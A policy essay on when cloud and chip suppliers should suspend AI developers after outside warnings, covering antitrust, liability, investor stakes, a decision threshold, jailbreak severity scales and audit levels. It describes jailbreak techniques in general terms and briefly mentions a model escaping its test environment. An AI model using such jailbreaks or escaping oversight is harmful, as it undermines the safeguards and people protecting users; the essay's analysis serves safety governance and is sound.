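A single supplier that refuses a customer faces little risk under American antitrust law unless it is close to being a monopolist. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies only to agreements, so several firms can refuse the same customer if each decides for itself. Parler's chief executive told the court that at least six very large hosting companies had turned Parler down. Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler* points out that this undermined Parler's antitrust claim, because it showed how many competitors Amazon had. An Amazon executive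 swore that the company never discusses one customer with another. That policy protects Amazon from accusations of conspiracy, but it would also stop Amazon from warning another customer about a dangerous developer.

An agreement to refuse is much riskier. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to four ways in which developers might pause dangerous work, taken from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. The same reasoning suggests how courts would treat the developers' suppliers.

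| Arrangement | Antitrust risk for developers, according to Felstead | The equivalent for suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each firm decides alone to pause | Little, because there is no agreement | Each supplier suspends a customer for its own reasons |
| Firms sign an agreement to pause | Considerable, because courts may condemn it automatically | Suppliers agree to refuse any developer whose model fails a test |
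| Firms hire the same auditor and each promises to pause if any model fails | Unclear, though a court might apply the rule of reason | Each supplier promises to act on the auditor's findings |
| The law requires a pause | None | The law requires suppliers to suspend the developer |

When firms jointly refuse to supply a customer, lawyers call it a group boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court treated group boycotts as automatically illegal mostly when the firms have market power or control something their competitors need. The three largest cloud companies fit that description rather well, and they compete with the developers they would be refusing.

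If compute providers jointly cut off a project, good intentions might not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe, and the Supreme Court rejected that justification. *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) is closer to a compute cut-off. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to an outside dealer and refused to tell him why. The Court held that the exchange's legal duty to police its members might have justified a boycott, but not without giving the dealer notice and a chance to respond. Compute providers would be in a weaker position than the exchange because they have no such duty.

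Antitrust is already an issue for AI developers. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that urged the industry to cooperate on slowing down and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later four subscribers sued the companies, arguing that a collective slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If public replies to an essay can prompt a lawsuit, a signed agreement between cloud companies almost certainly would.

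AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. The antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, and one noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. But most wanted official guidance, and several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Cloud companies could ask for such a letter before agreeing on a common test for dangerous models.

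American companies run much less antitrust risk by asking the government to act than by agreeing with each other to cut off a customer. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors that jointly lobby the government, even when their aim is to hurt a rival. The companies that called officials about Fable in June 2026 therefore took less risk than if they had agreed to stop serving Anthropic.

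### Ignoring the warning

A provider that ignores a warning can usually rely on the common-law rule that nobody has to protect strangers from a third party. But the warning makes it easier for victims to sue. To prove negligence, they have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and an email that described it in advance is excellent evidence. Negligent entrustment, the doctrine that covers lending a car to a drunk driver, requires that the lender knew or had reason to know of the danger. Juries can also award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a serious risk. Victims would still have to persuade a court that the provider owed them a duty, but a clear warning that the provider ignored might help persuade it.

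Some laws already penalise hosting companies for ignoring a notice. American copyright law protects them from damages over material their customers store, but only if they remove it promptly once they learn that it infringes. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for all illegal content. American law does the opposite for defamatory posts: in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable for them even after the victim had reported them. The judges feared that companies would otherwise remove whatever anyone complained about. AI warnings could create the same problem. If a provider became liable simply by ignoring a warning, a developer's competitor could get it suspended by sending a plausible letter.

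Providers might prefer not to receive warnings at all. The Supreme Court limited that strategy in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, by treating companies as knowing what they strongly suspect but deliberately avoid confirming. A provider that merely has no inbox for AI warnings has probably not gone that far. A provider's safest legal course is to forward any warning to the developer, keep a record and wait. Providers also have some protection if victims sue. Amazon's standard terms, for example, require customers to reimburse it for claims arising from their use of its service, although a developer that had caused a catastrophe might have no money left.

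A cloud provider that suspends a developer harms a company that knows who did it and can afford to sue. If the provider waits, it may harm nobody, or the people harmed may struggle to prove that the rented servers contributed. This difference probably influences providers more than any single legal rule.

### What suppliers own and what they could lose

Suppliers also have money at stake in the developers. Amazon and Google together held 28% of Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The table values those holdings at the offer price of $83 a share. Figures for OpenAI are older, and later share sales will have reduced Microsoft's percentage.

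| Supplier | Stakes in frontier developers | Developers' spending commitments | Its own models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, worth $161 billion; agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI | At least $110 billion from Anthropic by April 2036 | Nova |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic, worth $147 billion | At least about $121 billion from Anthropic by July 2033 | Gemini |
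| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; an undisclosed share of a $26 billion sale of Anthropic stock | $250 billion from OpenAI, announced in October 2025 | MAI |
| Nvidia | $10 billion of Anthropic stock from the same sale; $21 billion of SpaceX; agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI | Chip orders from most developers | Nemotron |

Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported Nvidia's purchase. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into Anthropic shares, which would raise its stake to 23.6%.

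Amazon's stake in Anthropic now matters more to it than the cloud rent Anthropic pays. Anthropic has committed to pay an average of about $900 million a month. If a safety scare cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper, or about a year and a half of that rent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn fees when customers buy Claude through their cloud accounts. According to Lichtenberg, these sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, four times their share in 2023.

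Other suppliers have lent developers money or tied their investments to the developers' sales. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes from the chip designer Broadcom that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that accumulates and is not yet paid in cash. Broadcom needs Anthropic to survive long enough to repay it. Google can make $30 billion of further funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. A warning that took a popular model off the market might therefore save Google from having to invest more, while reducing the value of its existing shares in Anthropic.

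None of these shareholders can use its stake to make Anthropic safer. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock, a class Anthropic created mainly for "strategic business partners". If they disagree with Anthropic about a dangerous model, they can argue with its managers, use their power as suppliers or go to the government.

Rivalry can make a supplier more eager to give a warning. Amazon's conduct in June 2026 looked odd because it had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to GeekWire, and Roytburg reported that Anthropic provided more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. The charitable explanation is that Amazon's researchers were alarmed by what they found. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Roytburg that Amazon was losing the race to build frontier models, so a setback for the leader didn't hurt it much.

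The financial figures make Hinchcliffe's explanation less likely. Amazon would have profited from rivalry only if its own models, or its stake in OpenAI, had gained more than its Anthropic holding lost. That was unlikely, since Amazon has never been a strong competitor at the frontier. The episode also shows that a large stake does not always stop a supplier from giving a warning. But Amazon only made phone calls. Suspending Anthropic's servers would also have cost it rental income, so financial ties probably discourage suppliers much more from suspending service than from giving warnings.

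Outsiders usually cannot tell which motive prevailed. Anthropic told investors that its partners' overlapping roles create conflicts that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) lists the same overlap among the cloud market's main failures and recommends laws separating cloud companies from their other businesses. Separation would remove a reason to doubt a provider's warning, but also some of the AI expertise that lets a provider judge a warning.

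### The objection to private gatekeepers

In a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*, Milton Friedman gave the classic argument against companies acting on their own view of the public good. He argued that an executive who spends shareholders' money on a social cause is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for elected officials.

Cloudflare protects websites from attacks. In August 2017 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, withdrew that protection from the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. He told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw someone off the internet, and added, "No one should have that power." He thought courts and legislatures should make such decisions because they are accountable and follow known procedures.

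Cloudflare reported that after it dropped the websites Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments sent it more requests to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own reasons back to it. A cloud company that suspended an American developer for endangering the public could expect similar requests about other customers.

Payment cut-offs show how much damage a few companies can do. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, although no court had convicted it of anything. WikiLeaks said the following October that it had lost 95% of its revenue. It had found new hosts within days of leaving Amazon, but could not easily replace the card networks. In 2013, more than two years into the blockade, Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Visa's local partner had broken its contract with the company that processed the donations, and ordered the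 partner to resume payments.

Officials can also use private firms to do what the law does not let them do directly. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that an Illinois sheriff had violated the Constitution by pressing Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site. The sheriff was right to suspect the site of facilitating prostitution. Federal authorities seized it in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to do so. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its views on guns. An AI developer could bring a similar claim if its insurer or cloud company dropped it after a call from an official and it could show that the official was punishing its opinions.

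Federal policy on banks has moved in the same direction. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to stop banks from closing accounts because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business, and to stop treating harm to a bank's reputation as a reason to drop a customer. If Congress applied a similar rule to cloud companies, a provider could no longer suspend a law-abiding developer because its model was dangerous.

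The best reply to Friedman and Prince is that suppliers cannot avoid choosing. Nvidia already decides which developers get scarce chips first, and insurers routinely refuse applicants. A supplier that ignores safety when allocating chips is still making a choice, and may help the more dangerous project. The Federalist's *Parler Lost Its First Legal Battle* (2021) complained of large technology companies' "stranglehold on the modern public square" but still agreed with the ruling for Amazon. Friedman's argument is also weaker when the supplier would help cause the harm, because refusing to take part in something dangerous is different from spending shareholders' money on a good cause.

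But a supplier's ordinary choices are easier to predict than its judgments about danger. A developer knows it will lose its servers if it does not pay, but it cannot know in advance which capability will alarm a particular executive.

### The case for acting unasked

John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, wrote the most widely accepted statement of what companies owe to people harmed by their customers. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed his *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in 2011, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google refer to them in their policies. According to the principles, a company should try to prevent harm that is directly linked to its services through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to the harm. A company with leverage over the customer should use it. A company with too little leverage should try to get more and, if it can't, consider ending the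 relationship, after weighing the harm that ending it might do.

On this view, a cloud company that knows a customer's model is likely to get people killed cannot excuse itself by saying that no law requires it to act. But the principles carry no penalties, and Ruggie wrote them mainly for abuses such as forced labour, where investigators can usually establish what is happening. A provider would find it harder to establish the facts about a disputed jailbreak.

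Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in a 1974 paper on environmental policy that when one option is irreversible and better information is on its way, it is worth giving something up to keep the other options open. Suppose that suspending a developer for a week would cost everyone involved a total of $500 million, and that its model would cause $1 trillion of harm if a warning about it is correct. If the developer is about to publish the weights and a suspension would prevent that, the suspension is worthwhile as long as the warning has more than a 0.05% chance of being correct. If the model stays on the developer's servers and the harm could come at any time over a year, a week's suspension avoids only one fifty-second of the expected harm, so the warning would need more than a 2.6% chance of being correct.

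The argument has a weakness, because these thresholds are so low that almost any frightening story could meet them if the imagined disaster were big enough. A supplier could then justify suspending every developer in turn.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in 2016, the unilateralist's curse. If several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, the one that most overestimates the step's benefits will take it. Suppose five suppliers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 23%. Anthropic has several cloud suppliers, so a mistaken suspension by one of them would be only a setback. A warning to the government is more dangerous in this respect, because one company's report can lead officials to take a model away from everyone, as in June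 2026.

The proposed remedy is for each actor to consider what the others think before acting alone. Suppliers could do this without agreeing to refuse service to anyone. Felstead notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share some safety information. Exchanging test results carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a response, provided each company then decides for itself.

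Past cut-offs give each side some support. Microsoft restored Nayara's services two days after Nayara went to court, which suggests that a supplier can reverse a suspension quickly. But Parler was offline for about five weeks, and WikiLeaks' card payments stopped for years. How long the damage lasted depended less on the supplier's reasons than on how easily the customer could find another supplier. By that measure, one cloud company would have a much stronger case for suspending Anthropic for a week on its own judgment than Nvidia would for cutting off SpaceX, or the three largest cloud companies would for all refusing a start-up. Unfortunately, the suspensions that are easiest to defend are also the least likely to stop a dangerous model, because the customer can switch suppliers.

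Much less is known about the harm that results when firms hold back, since nobody can count the disasters that an early suspension would have prevented. But Prince's conduct suggests that few executives would stay neutral in an emergency. On 31 August 2022 Cloudflare publicly defended its reluctance to drop customers, while campaigners were urging it to abandon Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed people and published their addresses. Three days later it blocked the site. Prince wrote that Cloudflare would normally have waited for the legal process, but that threats to people's lives were escalating faster than the authorities could respond.

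## What evidence would justify acting on an outsider's finding

A supplier that receives a warning about a customer's model usually has to judge harm that has not happened yet. Cloudflare could read the threats on Kiwi Farms before it blocked the site. A cloud provider warned that a model could help someone make a pathogen has a researcher's claim, perhaps some prompts and answers, and little idea how dangerous those answers are. It needs to know whether others can reproduce the result, whether the model adds much to what is already available, whether someone with no stake has checked the finding, and whether cutting off the customer would reduce the danger.

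### What a finding has to show

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a useful report gives the exact prompts, the model's version and settings, and the number of successes and failures. A technique that works nine times in ten is a different finding from one that worked once in 500 tries, although the difference may matter little to an attacker who can automate the attempts.

Whoever repeats the test also has to judge how useful the answers are. In 2023 researchers reported that GPT-4 complied with 43% of forbidden requests translated into Scots Gaelic. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) found that the answers from this kind of trick are much less useful than such figures suggest, and that jailbreaks often make a model less capable as well as more compliant. Judging is hardest in biology, because nobody responsible will make a pathogen to test the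 instructions, so experts have to read them and estimate whether they would work.

A jailbreak is not enough evidence to justify cutting off a developer. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A supplier that acted whenever a model had a jailbreak would have to cut off every developer.

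The finding therefore has to show what the model adds. The quickest check is to try the same prompts on other models, as Anthropic did in June. A better check compares how people perform with and without the model. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat, some with only the internet and some with GPT-4 as well. The GPT-4 users scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That result is weak evidence about today's far more capable models, but the method would still work on them. Such a trial takes weeks, which may be longer than a supplier can wait.

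Comparisons with other models also have a weakness, because if every developer can excuse a dangerous capability by pointing to a competitor's model, nobody has to fix anything. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the non-profit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and its subtitle calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". A finding that several models share a danger is a good reason not to single out one developer, but it may also be a reason to worry about all of them.

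Someone other than the reporter and the developer should check the finding, ideally with access to both the model and the original report. Moussouris had the report in June, but Anthropic had chosen her, and officials dismissed her opinion. A checker whom both sides accept before a dispute starts would be much harder to dismiss.

### A threshold for acting

Let *p* be the chance that a finding is right and *H* the harm the model would then do beyond what other models already allow. Let *r* be the share of that harm the supplier's response would prevent, and *C* the loss the response would cause to everyone it affects.

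If the supplier does nothing, the expected harm is p × H. If it acts, it causes the cost C for certain, and the expected harm falls to p × (1 − r) × H. Acting is better when

C + p × (1 − r) × H < p × H

which simplifies to

p × r × H > C

Dividing both sides by r × H gives the lowest chance of being right that justifies acting: C ÷ (r × H).

Suppose, for illustration, that cutting off a developer costs $2 billion, that the harm would be $100 billion, and that the cut-off would prevent a fifth of it. The threshold for acting is then a 10% probability that the finding is right ($2 billion ÷ $20 billion). Now suppose the developer can move to another provider within days, so the cut-off prevents only 2% of the harm. The threshold rises to 100%. Even a supplier certain that the finding was right would only break even, so stronger evidence could not make the cut-off worth more than it costs.

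The threshold changes a great deal with the type of response. All the figures below are invented, and H is $100 billion throughout.

| Response | Cost (C) | Share of harm prevented (r) | Lowest chance that justifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get the developer to block the technique | $20 million | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Suspend the developer for a week | $100 million | 0.02 | 5% |
| End the contract, when the developer cannot easily move | $2 billion | 0.2 | 10% |
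| End the contract, when the developer can easily move | $2 billion | 0.02 | 100% |

Reversible steps need less evidence mainly because they do less harm if the finding is wrong. They also keep options open, as Arrow and Fisher argued. If a second test fails to reproduce the finding three days into a week's suspension, the supplier can restore service and avoid further losses. If the test reproduces it, p is higher and a longer suspension may be justified.

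Some steps that look reversible have permanent effects. A start-up can run out of money during a week without servers. Suspension also warns the developer, so any later cut-off prevents less harm. A provider that expects to need a full cut-off might do better to test the finding quietly first.

A frightening enough story can also meet this threshold, so a supplier should not estimate H until someone has reproduced the finding and compared the model with others. It should also lower p when a claim grows more extreme without better evidence, since most stories of imminent catastrophe turn out to be false.

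### What a second test is worth

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 alarming reports, of which 50 are right, and has an independent team repeat each test. The team confirms 45 of the 50 correct reports but wrongly confirms 5% of the other 950, about 48. A confirmed report therefore has about a 49% chance of being right, up from 5% before the test was repeated, and an unconfirmed one has about a 0.6% chance.

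With the 10% threshold above, the provider should ignore an untested report and act on one that has passed. The test changes the decision, which is what makes it valuable. On average, in these invented figures, testing a report is worth about $700 million:

(0.045 × $20 billion) − (0.0925 × $2 billion) ≈ $0.7 billion

The first term is the harm that acting on a correct, confirmed report prevents, and the second is the cost of acting on every confirmed report, right or wrong. If the harm would build up evenly over a year, waiting three weeks for a test would lose about $50 million of that benefit, but testing first would still be well worth it. Acting before the test is justified only when most of the harm could come within days, for example because the developer is about to publish the weights.

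Most reports in the example are wrong, so even a test that rules out 95% of the wrong ones leaves roughly as many false alarms as real dangers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have rated flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI had no equivalent in June 2026. In early July Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the scale it was developing with the cloud companies. It scores a jailbreak on four axes.

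| Axis | Question | High score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing that existing tools cannot do |
| Breadth | On how many targets and types of attack does it work? | Many | A single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort turns it into a working attack? | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
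| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of it? | Already public | Took specialists months to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The assessor adds up the scores to reach one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor rates it CJS-0 and stops scoring.

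An assessor can raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), a jailbreak that developers cannot fix soon, and a jailbreak that might become worse when combined with known ones. The rule stops developers from arguing down a high score, which is the abuse to expect when they rate their own models. But it also prevents assessors from correcting a level that the rubric has set too high.

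Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In three hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw. Two are set in that month and assume that no other tool could find it, and Anthropic rates those jailbreaks as more severe. The third is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

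A severity rating therefore needs a date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly said in a February 2026 report on cyber thresholds that what counts as an advanced capability today may be routine defensive practice later. A supplier that received a CJS-3 report in March would need someone to rate it again before acting on it in September.

#### What the scale leaves out

The CJS scale covers only hacking, so it has no level for a jailbreak that produces usable instructions for a nerve agent, or for a model that escapes from its test environment without being prompted to. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards.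 The idea comes from the categories the Energy Department uses for nuclear facilities.

The draft also contains no recommended response for a cloud provider at any level of the scale, though Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately once it has confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. The scale's four axes help to estimate H in the formula and how soon the harm might come, but they don't measure the chance that the report is right or the share of harm a cut-off would prevent.

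Anthropic also had an interest in the scale's design. In June it defended itself by arguing that weaker models could do what Amazon had reported, and its scale gives CJS-0 to any jailbreak whose results weaker models could match. The rule is sensible, and Amazon is helping to develop the scale. But officials had worried that a trivial bypass might lead to a serious one, and rating the trivial one zero leaves little room for that concern.

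### Critics and revisions

Resilient Cyber's main criticism of Anthropic's first outline of the scale was that a severity score ignores context. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is the same. It cited research that found fixing software flaws in order of CVSS severity alone no better than choosing them at random, because severity is a poor guide to whether attackers will use a flaw. The US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision framework that includes such questions.

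The newsletter also objected to companies owning the scale that rates their own models. It preferred the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a rival scale from the security non-profit OWASP. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, which is a reason to discount the recommendation but not the objection.

A few days before Anthropic's outline, CNAS suggested four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of them resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. This matters more as customers give models more work to do alone. CNAS also matches responses to severity, from patching the jailbreak, through checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. It addresses these responses to the government and developers, and suggests officials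 could also help likely victims strengthen their defences.

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which is close to Anthropic's approach. An industry-wide scale makes it less likely that each laboratory will invent its own, but developers still control it.

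Developers' own safety frameworks could be another standard. If a developer has promised not to release a model above some level of danger, a supplier could ask only whether the finding shows that the developer broke that promise. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

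### What banks, web hosts and software companies require

Other industries have had to decide how much evidence a private firm needs before it reports or acts against someone. Their rules usually include a safe harbour, which legally protects firms or people who follow them.

American banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves crime. They normally have 30 days to file the report and must not tell the customer about it. The law protects them from being sued over the report, although federal appeals courts disagree on whether they must have acted in good faith. The standard is low because a report is a tip that investigators decide how to use, and it does not freeze the account.

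British law combines the tip with a short freeze. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money asks the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If it refuses, the payment normally waits up to 31 more days. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal defined suspicion as thinking there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that something is true. HSBC customer Jayesh Shah later sued the bank for more than $300 million over payments it had delayed in this way. He lost in 2012 because the bank's suspicion had been genuine.

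American copyright law lets a complainant get material taken down without proving anything in court. The complainant must identify the work and the copy, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swear to be acting for the owner. The host promptly removes the material and tells the customer. If the customer objects, the host restores it within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. A host that follows these steps is not liable to either side, and a complainant who knowingly lies has to pay damages.

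Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately to the company that can fix it, with a working demonstration. They publish after a deadline, to put pressure on slow companies. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge researchers who act in good faith, but companies can still sue them.

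| | Bank reports (US) | Copyright notices (US) | Software flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence needed | Suspicion | Sworn statement and good-faith belief | Working demonstration |
| Who receives it | A government unit | The host | The company that made the software |
| Immediate effect on the accused | None | Material goes offline | None, until the deadline |
| Who has protection | The bank | The host | The researcher, from federal prosecution |
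| Chance to reply | None, since the report is secret | Counter-notice | Private discussion with the researcher |

Banks and security researchers can report without doing much immediate harm to the accused, so the standard of evidence can be based on what the recipient needs. Copyright notices lead to immediate action on weak evidence, which is tolerable when the result is that a video is offline for two weeks. This would be a poor model for frontier AI, because suspending Fable 5 for about as long disrupted customers around the world.

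A cloud provider could sensibly borrow from each. Suspicion would be enough for it to forward a warning to the developer or the government, since that takes little effort. It could require a repeatable demonstration before suspending a customer, and give the customer a fixed period to reply. The British freeze may be the most useful precedent because it ends automatically. A suspension that lapsed unless an expert confirmed the finding would limit the damage from a mistake.

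None of the American safe harbours would protect that provider, because they cover suspected crimes, infringing material and research, not a law-abiding developer's dangerous model.

### Reporting a dangerous capability

Disclosing software flaws works because publication eventually helps users, who install the patch. But publishing a prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a pathogen helps nobody defend themselves, and the evidence that would convince a supplier is dangerous to share. A researcher might have to let the supplier's experts watch the test, or send the prompts to a government laboratory and give the supplier only the laboratory's conclusion.

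There is also less agreement on who decides that a problem is fixed. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it, and do not guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. An unknown researcher is unlikely to do better than a group with FAR.AI's contacts, and may turn to a supplier because the developer has not acted.

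A supplier should ask whether the developer has already seen the finding and how it replied. If the developer has fixed the problem and let someone check the fix, most of the reason to act is gone. If it has ignored a reproducible finding for a month, the case for suspension is stronger than the finding alone would make it.

### How much an audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues sort outside audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe what each level could detect and estimate its cost, with what they call very high uncertainty. The paper's contributors come from research groups, universities and an AI insurance company.

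| Level | Time and access | Can find | Would miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests the model with safety classifiers on and off | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, logs and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
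| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models and records | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

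Showing that a danger exists takes much less access than showing that it doesn't. One reliable demonstration that a model can write a working attack is enough, and an AAL-1 team could check it. An AAL-1 audit that found nothing would be weak evidence of safety, because the auditors might not have tried hard enough or the developer might have hidden something. So a supplier can act on a danger found in a short audit, but should not dismiss a finding that others have reproduced because a short audit found nothing.

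Checking a developer's claim to have fixed a problem falls in between. The auditor has to confirm that the repaired model it tested is the one customers use, and Brundage and colleagues include that check only from AAL-2 upwards. That check could take months, far longer than most suspensions could reasonably last, so a supplier might have to restore service on weaker evidence than it would like and keep testing the public version.

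Audit results also go out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) concludes that audits of the model itself give the strongest direct signal about dangerous capabilities but lose their value fastest. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A supplier should apply the same rule to an outsider's warning about a version the developer has since replaced.

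They also want policymakers and developers to protect auditors and researchers who work in good faith and follow good practice. That would make findings easier to produce, but it wouldn't protect a cloud provider that suspended a customer because of one.

### False alarms and warnings from rivals

Famous jailbreaks are often disputed. Resilient Cyber mentions that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5 with unusual characters and fictional stories. When SecurityWeek asked Anthropic about a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken the model, the company replied that what the researcher had shown was not a jailbreak. Anthropic said that persuading a model to continue after it has refused is a familiar weakness, and that a true jailbreak must get past the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated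 cyberattack.

That is a reasonable test, but Anthropic applied it to its own product. A supplier would want someone else to run the prompts and decide whether the answers gave meaningful help.

Easy reporting also produces too many reports. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because a bank can be fined for missing one but risks almost nothing by filing an unnecessary one. Copyright notices have a similar problem. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that nearly 30% of the requests it studied were of questionable validity.

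Competitors exploit such systems. In an earlier study of notices sent to Google, Urban and Quilter (2006) found that 57% of demands to remove links from search results came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. An AI developer has much more to gain from getting a rival suspended than a shop has from getting a competitor's link removed.

A rival's motive matters less when the supplier can repeat the test. If a prompt makes a model write ransomware, it doesn't matter who sent it. The bias is more likely to be in what the rival chose to test, since it has reason to search a competitor's model for weeks and never run the same prompts on its own. A supplier can correct for this by running them on the rival's models too. It can also ask anyone who reports a finding to declare their financial interests, give priority to those whose past findings proved right, and stop reading reports from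 those who repeatedly send false ones. EU law already requires online platforms to do much the same with notices about illegal content.

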